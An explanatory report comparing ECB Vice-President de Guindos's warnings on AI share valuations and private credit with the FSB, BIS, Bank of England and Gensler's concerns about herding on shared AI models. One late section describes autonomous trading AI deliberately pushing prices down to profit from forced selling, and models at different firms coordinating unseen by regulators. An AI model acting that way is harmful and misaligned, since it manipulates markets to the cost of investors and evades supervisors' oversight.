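# Luis de Guindos's warnings on AI and financial stability compared with other regulators' views

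## Who gave the warnings and what each is responsible for

Luis de Guindos was Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the countries that use the euro, from June 2018 to the end of May 2026. He warned that investors might be paying too much for shares in artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and in his last weeks in office he also warned that AI could help attackers find weaknesses in banks' computer systems. Other authorities have also looked at AI and finance, and several started from a different worry, that banks and funds might come to rely on the same few AI systems. The four most relevant to this comparison are the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), both international bodies in Basel; the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC); and Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission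 (SEC) until January 2025. Their powers differ, since only some of these authorities can give orders and the rest can only publish their views.

### What they are all trying to protect

Their common subject is financial stability, the ability of the financial system to keep supplying payments, credit and insurance when a shock hits it. Suppose a large company goes bankrupt on Monday. If people can still pay by card on Tuesday and sound businesses can still borrow, the system is stable, however much the company's shareholders have lost. The ECB's definition, on its page *Financial stability*, sets a similar threshold, which is disruption severe enough to hurt the real economy. Even a steep fall in share prices does not meet that threshold by itself.

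A fall in technology share prices can pose a systemic risk if the losses spread. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads until the whole financial system stops working properly. The ECB's *A quick guide to macroprudential policies* (2017) gives the example of the crisis that began in 2007, when several European countries fell into recession and many banks needed rescuing. The guide lists asset price bubbles first among the things that can lead to systemic risk, which is why a central banker has reason to comment on technology share prices.

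Macroprudential policy means rules and supervision meant to protect the whole financial system rather than single firms. The usual example is a limit on how much home buyers may borrow. One bank that lends a family most of the price of a house may be taking a sensible risk, but if every bank does it, house prices and household debt rise together. The limit slows both. Regulators can also make banks hold extra capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.

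Both of those tools work on banks, but much of finance runs through non-banks, such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers, pension funds and private lenders. A fund may let its investors withdraw at short notice but own bonds that take weeks to sell at a good price. If many investors leave at once, the fund has to sell the bonds in a hurry. This fire sale pushes down their price, so anyone else holding them loses too. Banks lend to non-banks and trade with them, so the losses can spread to a bank that never owned the bonds.

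### De Guindos and the ECB

Before joining the ECB, de Guindos had been Spain's economy minister since 2011, according to the biography *Luis de Guindos* on the website of EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority. As Vice-President he sat on the ECB's six-member Executive Board and on its Governing Council, which sets interest rates. He was responsible for macroprudential policy, financial stability and risk management, according to Brussels Signal's *Croatia’s Vujčić takes over as ECB vice-president* (2026).

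The main product of that part of the ECB is the *Financial Stability Review*, a twice-yearly report on risks to the euro area's financial system. The ECB prepares it with a committee drawn from the euro area's national central banks and their EU counterparts. The Vice-President signs the foreword and presents the report when it comes out. De Guindos also previewed it each November at Euro Finance Week, a bankers' conference in Frankfurt. In one of these speeches, *Financial stability in the euro area* (2025), he said he had taken part in every opening session since joining the ECB.

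Newspapers tend to report three kinds of text as "the ECB warns": de Guindos's speeches and interviews, what the ECB published under his foreword, and the longer articles by ECB staff inside the *Review*. These carry different weight, and they are not separate pieces of evidence. On 18 November 2024, in his speech *Financial stability in the euro area* (2024), de Guindos raised the possibility of an AI-related asset price bubble; Central Banking's *ECB vice-president warns of US AI bubble* quotes the passage. Two days later the *Review* appeared with almost the same sentence, which Reuters' *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024) attributed to the ECB, so both articles report the same warning.

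The *Review* is meant to make policymakers, the industry and the public aware of systemic risks, and it is not binding. The ECB also assesses the macroprudential measures that national authorities adopt in the countries whose banks it supervises, and it can impose stricter ones. It can therefore make euro area banks hold more capital against a fall in the markets, but it cannot use these powers to bring down the price of American technology shares, so de Guindos could do little about those prices beyond giving a warning.

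De Guindos's term ended on 31 May 2026, as the ECB (2026) had announced in February, and Boris Vujčić took over the next day for a single eight-year term. Vujčić had run Croatia's central bank since 2012 and brought the country into the euro in 2023. The November 2026 edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) therefore carries Vujčić's name. Its material on AI includes staff articles on AI adoption and on AI and cybersecurity, but none of it is by de Guindos. His last statement as Vice-President is an *Interview with Expansión* (2026), a Spanish business newspaper, which the ECB published on the day he left. Asked which risk kept him awake, he declined to pick one because, in his view, a financial crisis never has a single cause; one factor sets it off and the others amplify it.

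### The other voices

The FSB is the broadest of the four and has the least legal power. The G20, a group of large economies, decided to create it at a summit in London on 2 April 2009, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Financial and economic institutions*. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 25 jurisdictions, along with international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. According to its *Organisational Structure and Governance* page, members decide by consensus and a single assembly, the Plenary, adopts every report. Nothing they adopt is legally binding; national authorities have to turn it into rules themselves. The FSB gave its view of AI on 14 November 2024 in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which revisits a 2017 report written before ChatGPT. It names four main weaknesses that AI could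 make worse: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and poorly understood models and data. The report also acknowledges that nobody has comprehensive data on how much AI financial firms use, which limits how firm its conclusions can be.

The BIS is older, founded in 1930, and belongs to its 63 member central banks, according to its *Overview*. It takes their deposits and manages money for them, gives their governors a place to meet, and employs economists whose research central banks read closely. It has no authority over commercial banks. Its fullest treatment of AI is a chapter of its *Annual Economic Report* of June 2024, "Artificial intelligence and the economy: implications for central banks". The BIS's Financial Stability Institute, which helps supervisors around the world apply international standards, later wrote *Financial stability implications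 of artificial intelligence* (2025), a short summary of the FSB's report rather than a separate assessment.

The FPC, by contrast, can give regulators orders. Britain created it in 2011, after a banking crisis in which supervisors had monitored individual banks but not the system as a whole. Its thirteen members are six senior Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (the UK's markets and conduct regulator), five outside experts, and a non-voting Treasury official. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page describes two kinds of power. A direction is a binding instruction to the Financial Conduct Authority or to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. A recommendation to either regulator is made on a "comply or explain" basis, which means the regulator must follow it or explain publicly why it won't.

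*The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, another Bank of England document, lists the areas in which the committee can give directions: capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, limits on how much banks may borrow relative to their capital, and limits on mortgages. The list does not include a bank's choice of AI model or cloud company, so the committee would have to make recommendations on those. The committee set out its thinking on AI on 9 April 2025 in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), part of an occasional series on single topics. The paper describes how AI could threaten financial stability and how the committee plans to monitor and reduce those risks. The committee's regular views on markets appear in the Bank's twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* and in the record it publishes after each meeting. The October 2025 record discussed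 the share prices of AI companies.

Gensler is the only individual besides de Guindos to give a warning here. He chaired a different kind of agency, the SEC, from 17 April 2021 to 20 January 2025, according to its page *Gary Gensler*. The SEC writes binding rules for the markets in shares, bonds and investment funds, and takes offenders to court. On 6 December 2024, Gensler told the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where US regulators discuss systemic risk, that American capital markets totaled $120 trillion, nearly five times the size of the banking and credit union sector. In those remarks, published as *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks Before the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, he asked his successors to assess the danger of thousands of firms relying on a handful of AI models or data providers.

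Gensler had been making that argument for years. He and Lily Bailey wrote *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* in November 2020, when he was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and held no public office. The AI warnings are best read as his own rather than the SEC's. The SEC never turned the argument into a rule. In its own account of his chairmanship, it credits him with reforms to share trading, government bond markets and money market funds, but on AI says only that the agency "set the stage for important debates".

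### How separate these voices are

These institutions are less separate than the list of names implies. The ECB, the Bank of England, the SEC and the BIS are all members of the FSB. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, has chaired the FSB since 1 July 2025, and the FSB (2025) confirmed him for three years. Klaas Knot, then head of the Dutch central bank, was chair when the AI report came out, though an FSB (2024) chart from the month before shows Bailey running its committee on supervision and regulation. Bailey and Christine Lagarde, the ECB's President, also sit on the board of the BIS, which houses the FSB's staff and helps to pay for them.

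Some of these officials served together on the FSB committee that looks for weaknesses in the global financial system. An undated list from Gensler's time at the SEC, *Members of Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities*, includes Gensler, de Guindos, Bailey and Agustín Carstens, who then ran the BIS. The FSB's 2024 report also cites the BIS chapter of June 2024 and "The rise of artificial intelligence", an article by Leitner and colleagues on the ECB's staff in the May 2024 *Financial Stability Review*.

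None of this makes the analysis wrong, but when the FSB, the BIS, the ECB and the Bank of England all say that reliance on a few AI suppliers is dangerous, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Differences in emphasis may be more informative. De Guindos shared a committee with Gensler and almost certainly knew the argument about common models, yet most of his public warnings about AI were about share prices.

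### Three routes from AI to a crisis

In the first route, investors pay more for the shares and bonds of AI companies than the profits will justify. When prices fall, the losses spread through funds and lenders, especially those that borrowed to invest.

AI can also do damage if banks and funds use the same few models or the same data to make decisions, because their systems may lead them all to sell, or to stop lending, at the same time.

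The third route is technology failure and crime. Many firms may depend on one outside company for AI or cloud services, so a breakdown there would stop all of them at once. Attackers can also use AI to find and exploit flaws in financial firms' software.

The FSB's 2024 report and the FPC's 2025 paper are mostly about the second and third routes. Both cover what happens when financial firms use AI, whereas a pension fund can lose a lot of money on AI shares without using AI itself.

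| Date | Speaker | Document | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Gensler, with Lily Bailey | *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* | Shared decision-maker |
| May 2024 | ECB staff (Leitner and colleagues) | Article in the *Financial Stability Review* | Shared decision-maker; shared supplier and attack tool |
| June 2024 | BIS | Chapter of the *Annual Economic Report* | Shared decision-maker; shared supplier and attack tool |
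| 14 November 2024 | FSB | Report on AI and financial stability | Shared decision-maker; shared supplier and attack tool |
| 18 November 2024 | de Guindos | Speech at Euro Finance Week | Overpriced investment |
| 20 November 2024 | ECB, foreword by de Guindos | *Financial Stability Review* | Overpriced investment |
| 6 December 2024 | Gensler | Remarks to the Financial Stability Oversight Council | Shared decision-maker |
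| 9 April 2025 | FPC (Bank of England) | *Financial Stability in Focus* | Shared decision-maker; shared supplier and attack tool |
| October 2025 | FPC | Record of its meeting | Overpriced investment |
| 17 November 2025 | de Guindos | Speech at Euro Finance Week | Overpriced investment |
| 31 May 2026 | de Guindos | Interview with *Expansión* | Attack tool |
| November 2026 | ECB, foreword by Vujčić | *Financial Stability Review* | Overpriced investment; shared supplier and attack tool |

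## The share prices and debts of AI companies

In his public remarks on AI shares, from November 2024 to his last week in office, de Guindos became less willing to call the rise in prices a bubble but kept warning that prices could fall sharply.

### What de Guindos said from 2024 to 2026

In his speech of 18 November 2024, de Guindos said that a handful of companies, mostly American, made up a growing share of the stock market's value and earnings. He said this raised concerns about "the possibility of an asset price bubble connected to artificial intelligence". In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its future profits can justify, often because they expect to sell it for even more. He also thought investors were too relaxed in general. The extra return they expected for holding shares instead of safe bonds had fallen to a record low, and companies were paying unusually little extra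 to borrow.

By 17 November 2025 share prices had risen further, but de Guindos no longer used the word "bubble". He said that a few large US technology firms had become more closely tied to one another, which left markets exposed to "potential shocks to their AI-related business models". In 2024 he had worried about the size of these companies, and he now added that their plans for making money from AI might fail.

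Nine days later, when the ECB published its *Review*, de Guindos told reporters that "the possibility of an accident is going to be there," according to AFP's *ECB warns on stretched AI valuations and sovereign debt risks*. He added that companies were in better health than in the 1990s, when investors bid up internet shares before the dotcom crash. That week he also said that market prices reflected an assumption that the whole world would fully adopt AI, according to Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs*, which cited the Financial Times.

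De Guindos gave his fullest explanation on 1 December 2025 in *Interview with El Periódico*. He said it was "unlikely that this is a bubble", because today's AI companies have clear business plans, growing revenues and profits. He said prices could still fall, because investors were counting on three things together: no worsening of geopolitical tensions, further interest rate cuts in the United States and no recession. Asked how likely a sharp fall was, he did not give a probability.

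His contrast with the dotcom years is more reassuring about bankruptcies than about share prices. Suppose a company earns €1 billion a year and investors value it at €50 billion. If they later value it at €30 billion, its shares fall by 40% even though its profits haven't changed. The company survives and repays its lenders, but its shareholders have lost €20 billion.

In May 2026 de Guindos hardly mentioned AI shares. His statement in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns of elevated financial stability risks amid geoeconomic shock* (2026) is about the disruption of energy supplies by a war in the Middle East. His foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) describes asset prices in general as stretched. According to the newsletter Briefs (2026), he told CNBC on the same day that the risk of a stock market correction was "elevated" because of high valuations, geopolitics and public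 finances. The four headline points of the ECB's press release, *Financial stability vulnerabilities remain elevated as geoeconomic shock unfolds* (2026), don't mention AI either. Yet the *Review* has a section on AI shares and debt, so the ECB's analysis was becoming more detailed while its Vice-President's remarks became more general.

### How a fall in share prices could reach the banks

De Guindos described in pieces, across several speeches and interviews, how losses on AI shares could spread.

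The process begins with the concentration of the main global share indices in a few companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, which investors call the Magnificent Seven, carry so much weight that anyone who buys a fund tracking one of those indices is also betting on AI. If one of the seven reports disappointing earnings, investors may start to doubt the others, partly because AI companies do so much business with one another, and their shares then fall together.

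The funds that own the shares come next. Many of them keep little cash to pay investors who leave. Take an invented fund with €3 million in cash and €97 million in shares:

| What happens | Cash | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | €3m | €97m | €100m |
| Shares fall by 20% | €3m | €77.6m | €80.6m |
| Investors withdraw 10%, or €8.06m | €0 | €72.54m | €72.54m |

After using all its cash, the fund still has to sell €5.06 million of shares in a falling market. If other funds do the same and prices drop by another 5%, its remaining shares are worth €68.9 million. A second withdrawal of 10% would force it to sell €6.9 million of shares, more than the first time, because it has no cash left. The ECB had warned in November 2024 that funds short of cash could have to sell assets and push prices down further, according to investingLive's *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks*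 (2024).

The example assumes slightly more cash than is typical. Euro area equity funds held only about 2% of their assets in cash in early 2026, down from 4% in early 2020, according to the ECB. The 10% withdrawal, however, is severe. The ECB estimates that investors withdraw on average 3.6% of equity funds' assets within six months of an especially severe geopolitical shock. In the example, that would be €2.9 million, which the fund could just about pay from its cash. An AI crash might frighten investors more than a war does, and some funds would face far larger withdrawals than the average, but a 20% fall does not automatically force funds to sell.

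Shares in the largest companies are also easy to sell. Fire sales are more dangerous in markets where buyers disappear in a panic, such as the market for high-yield bonds, the debt of companies with weak credit ratings. In April 2025, when new US tariffs unsettled investors, withdrawals from funds holding these bonds exceeded the funds' average cash holdings. The worst damage from a fall in AI shares might therefore occur in a different market, as investors sell risky assets of all kinds.

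Many hedge funds borrow, so they can be forced to sell even if none of their investors withdraw money. A hedge fund that buys €100 million of shares, half of it with borrowed money, loses 40% of its own money when the shares fall by 20%. Its lenders may then demand more cash or collateral immediately, forcing it to sell shares.

In the December interview, de Guindos said his "fundamental warning" was about the close links between banks and private equity, private credit and hedge funds. Banks both lend to these funds and depend on them for money. Euro area banks owe non-banks more than non-banks owe them, and the ECB notes that much of this funding is short-term, so a fund that needs cash can withdraw it quickly. The banks may respond by lending less to hedge funds, which then have to sell even more assets. De Guindos still considered European banks robust, and said only that an incident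 among these funds "could have an impact" on the banks.

### How much euro area investors could lose

Euro area investors have doubled their holdings of shares in the past decade and quadrupled their holdings of American ones, according to the same *Review*. Households own many of these shares through funds. *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), puts households' exposure to US technology shares at around €440 billion. A 20% fall would cost them €88 billion, but people who bought with their own savings don't have to sell. When the war in the Middle East began, funds owned mainly by households again had smaller withdrawals than other funds.

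De Guindos was more worried about private markets than their size would suggest. These are investments in companies that do not trade on an exchange, including loans that funds and insurers make directly to companies, known as private credit. In November 2025 he said that euro area private markets held just over €700 billion in assets, against about €30 trillion in the banks. But the borrowing happens at several levels, outsiders can't easily check what the assets are worth, and banks and insurers have growing ties to the funds. He said the financial crisis had shown how this combination could turn a local shock into a systemic one.

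Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, which may lose customers to AI, so the funds lose money on these loans if AI does better than expected. Private credit could also become an important source of money for AI data centres, and lenders lose money on those loans if AI does worse than expected. Lenders are badly placed to bet on how AI will do, because they earn only interest when a company succeeds but can lose the whole loan when it fails.

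Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets*, measured euro area institutions' exposure to private credit. Insurers had about €211 billion, or 2.3% of their assets, and pension funds had €52 billion, or 1.4%. Banks had €62.5 billion, only 0.2% of their assets. But a few large banks and insurers hold most of their sectors' exposure, so one of them could have a serious problem that these averages don't show.

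The same ECB economists then simulated a severe shock in three stages:

- In private credit, 10% of ordinary loans default and lenders lose half of each, while 30% of loans to software companies default and lenders lose 80% of each. This works out at a loss of 5% on ordinary loans and 24% on software loans.
- Software companies default at the same rate on their high-yield bonds and on loans that banks have sold to investors.
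- Share prices fall by 30% and high-yield bonds lose 25% of their value.

Banks lost at most 1.3% of their equity after all three stages. Insurers and pension funds lost more, mostly in the third stage. But the economists assumed the third stage, so the exercise doesn't show whether defaults in private credit would cause a 30% fall in shares. The results do suggest that the loans themselves are a manageable problem for the euro area, and that a wider panic would cause most of the losses. Even then, insurers and pension funds could usually wait for prices to recover, since their customers can't all demand their money at once.

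### Whether a correction is likely

In the blog post of 17 August 2026, Andersson and colleagues went further than de Guindos had, writing that a correction of current stock market valuations "is likely". American shares were close to their most expensive ever by one common measure, the ratio of share prices to average earnings over ten years. The post carries the usual notice that it gives its authors' views, not necessarily the ECB's.

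Their argument is partly about overconfidence, but they also argue that prices can rise and then fall even if investors are perfectly rational. When a technology is new, nobody knows how much it will earn. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share, while the possible gain is enormous, so it makes sense to pay a lot. At this stage a failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning many others. As the whole economy adopts the technology, a failure would hurt almost every company, and owning many companies no longer protects investors. They then want a higher return for taking the risk, so they will buy only at a lower price. Shares can fall for this reason even though the technology works and profits are growing.

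The paper applies this pattern to railways, electricity, radio and the internet. According to the paper, however, nobody can know in advance when a correction will come, and prices might first rise so far that they would still be above today's level afterwards. A forecast with no date and no price is very hard to prove wrong. It gives banks and funds a reason to be ready for a fall at any time, but it doesn't help an investor decide whether to sell.

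Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was less worried about share prices. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at an ECB conference on 30 June, Adrian (2026) asked whether the valuations of AI firms were a source of systemic risk. Valuations in the broad American market had been around the 95th percentile earlier in the year, meaning that they had been lower about 95% of the time in the past. By June they had fallen to about the 80th, partly because companies kept earning more than expected. He also noted that investors were distinguishing between companies. Some chipmakers' shares had done very well while many software shares had fallen, whereas in a classic bubble he would expect the whole sector to rise. To him, the episode did not look like a classic bubble, "at least so far".

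The point about earnings is strong and close to what de Guindos said in December. The point about software is weaker. Software companies' shares fell partly because investors thought AI would disrupt their business, but people who are too optimistic about AI would think that too. The fall therefore doesn't show that investors have priced the AI companies correctly.

### From shares to debt

Adrian was more concerned about how companies pay for AI and how long their profits will last. He said the largest technology firms were borrowing to fund about half of their AI investment, and chips and data centres can go out of date quickly. A company that takes out a ten-year loan for chips that are useful for five years has to spend the second five years paying for equipment it no longer uses. It can afford this if its profits last, but they may not, because free models compete with paid ones and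 the leading AI developers compete with each other.

History also suggests that debt affects the risk of a crisis. In its May 2026 *Review*, the ECB reported that financial crises had not tended to follow rapid growth in either share prices or business debt alone. When both grew very fast, a crisis followed within two years in 15% of cases. Business debt was growing slowly in both the United States and the euro area at the time, but the ECB concluded that it should keep watching whether borrowing for AI pushed it up.

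By November its tone had changed. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026), published by the Swedish outlet Realtid, reported that in a speech on 16 November 2026 Vujčić named AI and government bonds as the two risks that had grown most in a year. The concern now included record borrowing, financing arrangements that outsiders can't easily understand, and competition with governments for investors' money. In his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026), published two days after the speech, Vujčić wrote that AI firms were adding debt and that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

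In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker might invest €10 billion in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by €10 billion, though no outside customer has paid anything for AI. An investor who looks only at the sales figures may think demand is much higher than it is. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

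AI companies have been issuing bonds in euros to help pay for their infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), so a fall in AI valuations would hurt euro area bondholders as well as shareholders. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reported that the ECB thought trouble with financing and competition from cheaper AI models could disappoint investors.

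De Guindos had brought up the dotcom years to explain why the present was different. A year later the ECB was drawing parallels with them, and warned that a wave of initial public offerings by large companies could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The ECB thought banks had little direct exposure. Like de Guindos, Vujčić expected any trouble to reach them through non-banks.

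The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) raised similar concerns. It had discussed AI share prices in October 2025. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that this made stress more likely to spread across the financial system. Unlike de Guindos, the FPC also warned that AI investment needs so much capital that it may be pushing up interest rates around the world, at a time when many governments and some households are already struggling with their debts. An AI boom could therefore cause financial strain even while it continues.

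The same report contains some reassuring evidence. Expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly since July, and weaknesses the committee had already identified made some market movements worse. Yet little of this spread from one market to another, and the British financial system coped. Since there was no crash, this shows only that the system can handle smaller shocks.

Overpriced AI shares are not among the four main weaknesses in the FSB's 2024 report, and Gensler's warnings were about shared models.

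### What de Guindos wanted done

De Guindos never proposed a measure aimed at AI shares. In his November speeches in both 2024 and 2025, he called for keeping the capital rules for banks and strengthening the rules for non-banks. In 2024 he also said it was no time to roll back regulation and wanted to keep the limits on how much households can borrow. A year later he also asked for better data on private markets. He told *El Periódico* that the rules for the funds need to be global because many of them operate outside Europe.

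Capital lets a bank absorb the loss when a hedge fund fails to repay it. The ECB suggested that authorities should be able to make investors give funds longer notice before withdrawing. With a month's notice, the fund in the example could sell its €5.06 million of shares gradually, and some of its investors might calm down. Neither remedy would protect a household whose index fund loses a fifth of its value.

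The rules for banks already exist, and the main task is to keep them, but progress on rules for non-banks has been slow. By May 2026 the EU had still not fully adopted the FSB's 2021 proposals for money market funds, which investors use almost like bank accounts. Vujčić now wants Europe to rely more on markets and less on banks to finance new businesses, with new rules to keep the system safe, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). If this shift happens before the rules are ready, non-banks, which de Guindos trusted least, will hold more of Europe's savings.

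## AI systems that make the same decisions at the same time

Gary Gensler warned about financial firms that rely on the same AI to make decisions, and he called the result herding. Firms that get the same advice will act alike even if they don't copy one another.

### Gensler's argument

Gensler and Bailey's *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), published two years before ChatGPT came out, describes five ways in which wide use of deep learning could make the financial system fragile. Deep learning is the kind of AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data through many layers of simple calculations. The simplest of the five dangers is that different models may rely on the same data. "Models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions," Gensler and Bailey wrote, in a passage quoted by Vereckey in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns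 about AI and finance*. Their precedent was the period before the 2008 crisis, when much of the financial industry relied on three rating agencies to judge complicated bundles of debt and so shared the agencies' mistakes.

Firms can also become alike for reasons that have little to do with the software. People who trained together tend to build similar models, and chatbots that give investment advice may steer many customers the same way. Regulation can also make firms more alike, according to Axios' account of the paper, *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023). If regulators approve only certain kinds of AI, firms will probably all buy from the few large suppliers that are sure to pass.

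As SEC chair, Gensler added an economic reason to expect only a few models. In *Isaac Newton to AI* (2023), a speech to the National Press Club, he pointed out that AI needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favors large companies. Other firms build applications on top of a large model, and the data from those applications improves the model. *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. ‘will be the center of future crises’* (Morris and Daniel, 2023) reports that he expected the United States to end up with two or three such models. This would create what he called a monoculture, in which many financial firms rely on the same few models or data sources.

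Gensler illustrated the idea in *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech he gave at Yale in February 2024. In the film *Her*, a man discovers that the virtual assistant he loves is talking to 8,316 other people. Gensler asked his audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one model.

He also told his fellow regulators, in *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), that their agencies generally oversee particular firms or activities, whereas a shared model would connect all of them. Banks already have to check that their models work, but those checks mainly protect the bank that carries them out. Two months before those remarks, he had told the Financial Times that without regulation an AI-driven crisis within a decade was "nearly unavoidable", according to The Hill's *AI-caused financial crisis ‘nearly unavoidable’ without regulation* (2023). He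 expected it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His argument explains how such a crisis could happen but gives no basis for predicting when.

### Ten funds and one model

Suppose each of ten funds has a 10% chance of selling its shares on a given day. If the funds decide independently, the chance that all ten sell is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten follow the decisions of a single model, the chance is one in ten.

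| | Ten independent funds | Ten funds sharing one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one fund sells | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of sellers | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody sells | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten sell | 0.00000001% | 10% |
| Variance of the number of sellers | 0.9 | 9 |

On most days, the funds that share a model look calmer because none of them sells. A supervisor who inspects one fund will find the same 10% whether or not the funds share a model. The supervisor has to know which models the other nine funds use to see the danger, which is Gensler's point about regulators.

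The variance measures how widely the number of sellers swings around its average. For *n* funds that each sell with probability *p*, it is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two funds' decisions. It is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. Each fund contributes *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09, which makes 0.9 for all ten. Every fund also has nine others to move with, and with a shared model those links add 90 × 0.09, or 8.1. The total is 9.

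Real firms lie somewhere between these extremes, but in a large system even a weak correlation matters. If each of Gensler's 8,316 institutions again has a 10% chance of selling, about 832 sell on average. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing around that average, is 27 institutions if they decide independently. It rises to 251 if the correlation between any two institutions' decisions is only 0.01, which is too weak to notice by comparing two of them.

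The example overstates how similarly the funds would act. Funds that use the same model still give it different instructions and hold different portfolios, so they won't all get advice to sell. Human managers' decisions are also correlated, since they read the same news and panic together. Gensler's argument therefore depends on whether AI makes ρ higher than it already is among people.

### The SEC's proposal dealt with a different problem

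On 26 July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics", a term that covers AI and similar technologies. The commissioners voted 3–2 to issue the proposal (Powell, 2023, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*). The SEC (2023) said the rule was meant to stop brokers and investment advisers from putting their own interests ahead of their customers'. Firms would have had to look for such conflicts in the technology they use with investors, then eliminate or neutralize them (Debevoise, 2023, *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts*).

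For example, a trading app might learn which colors and notifications make a customer trade more often, and use them because the broker earns money on each trade. The proposed rule was aimed at this kind of conflict of interest. But two brokers with no conflict of interest could still share a model whose recommendations lead all their customers to sell on the same morning.

Gensler acknowledged to the Financial Times that the proposal did not solve what he called the "horizontal issue" of many institutions relying on one model. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, five months after he left, along with other proposals from his time in office. The SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says any future rule would need a new proposal. Investors lost a possible protection against manipulative apps, but the withdrawal made little difference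 to the risk of herding.

### What the FSB, the BIS and the Bank of England added

By the end of 2024, many international regulators shared Gensler's concern. The FSB warned that shared models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike, and that automation could strengthen the effect. In a stressed market, this could leave many sellers with few buyers. The BIS working paper *Intelligent financial system* (2024), by Aldasoro and colleagues, also lists herding among the risks of generative AI. But the FSB found that firms were mostly using AI for internal operations and regulatory compliance. Using a model to summarize documents, for example, can't start a sell-off, so in 2024 the warning was largely about how firms might use AI later.

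In its April 2025 paper, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) distinguished between markets and lending. In markets, it feared that trading firms with advanced AI would build up similar positions and then react alike under stress. The damage from lending would be slower. If a popular model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, many banks will charge restaurants too little interest for years and then take losses together in the next recession, even without a rush to sell assets.

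The committee was less sure than Gensler that a few models would dominate. It thought the cost of building models made this more likely, but freely available open-source models made it less likely. It agreed with him that the financial system can be unstable even when every firm manages its own risks well, because firms have little reason to consider what happens when they all act the same way.

De Guindos did not raise AI herding in his November 2024 or November 2025 speech, although ECB staff had covered it in May 2024. The risks that he and Gensler describe could still occur together. If a shared model led many funds to sell AI shares, those with little cash would be forced into fire sales.

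### Trading systems that act on their own

The FPC also considered AI systems that trade without a person approving each decision. Such a system might learn that it makes more money when markets are in trouble, and then act to cause trouble. For example, a system that has bet €50 million that a share will fall gains about €5 million on the bet if it can push the price down by 10%, perhaps by selling enough to force indebted funds to sell too. An instruction to make a profit could be enough to cause this behaviour if the system has no effective limits on how it makes money.

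This danger differs from monoculture because one large system could do it alone. Gensler and Bailey raised a related possibility in 2020, that models at different firms might communicate and coordinate, and that regulators might find out only afterwards. In April 2025 the committee saw no sign that autonomous AI trading models were widely used, but thought it plausible that they would be.

By November 2026 the committee could cite incidents. The Bank of England wrote that recent ones illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and when several interact. Aligning an agent means making it pursue what its developers and users want. The committee treated these incidents mainly as evidence of growing cyber and operational risk, so they do not show that trading agents have tried to profit from a crisis. But they weaken any assurance that a firm could prevent such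 behaviour through instructions alone.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Gensler could be right about herding even if he is wrong about there being only two or three dominant models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. A bank that adds a second supplier may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects.

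Training data can also make models alike. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff paper, compares several deep learning models trained on the same data with only minor settings changed, such as the random numbers used in training. The models made similar predictions, but the explanations for those predictions differed. Supervisors could therefore receive quite different explanations from two banks whose models are about to make the same decision.

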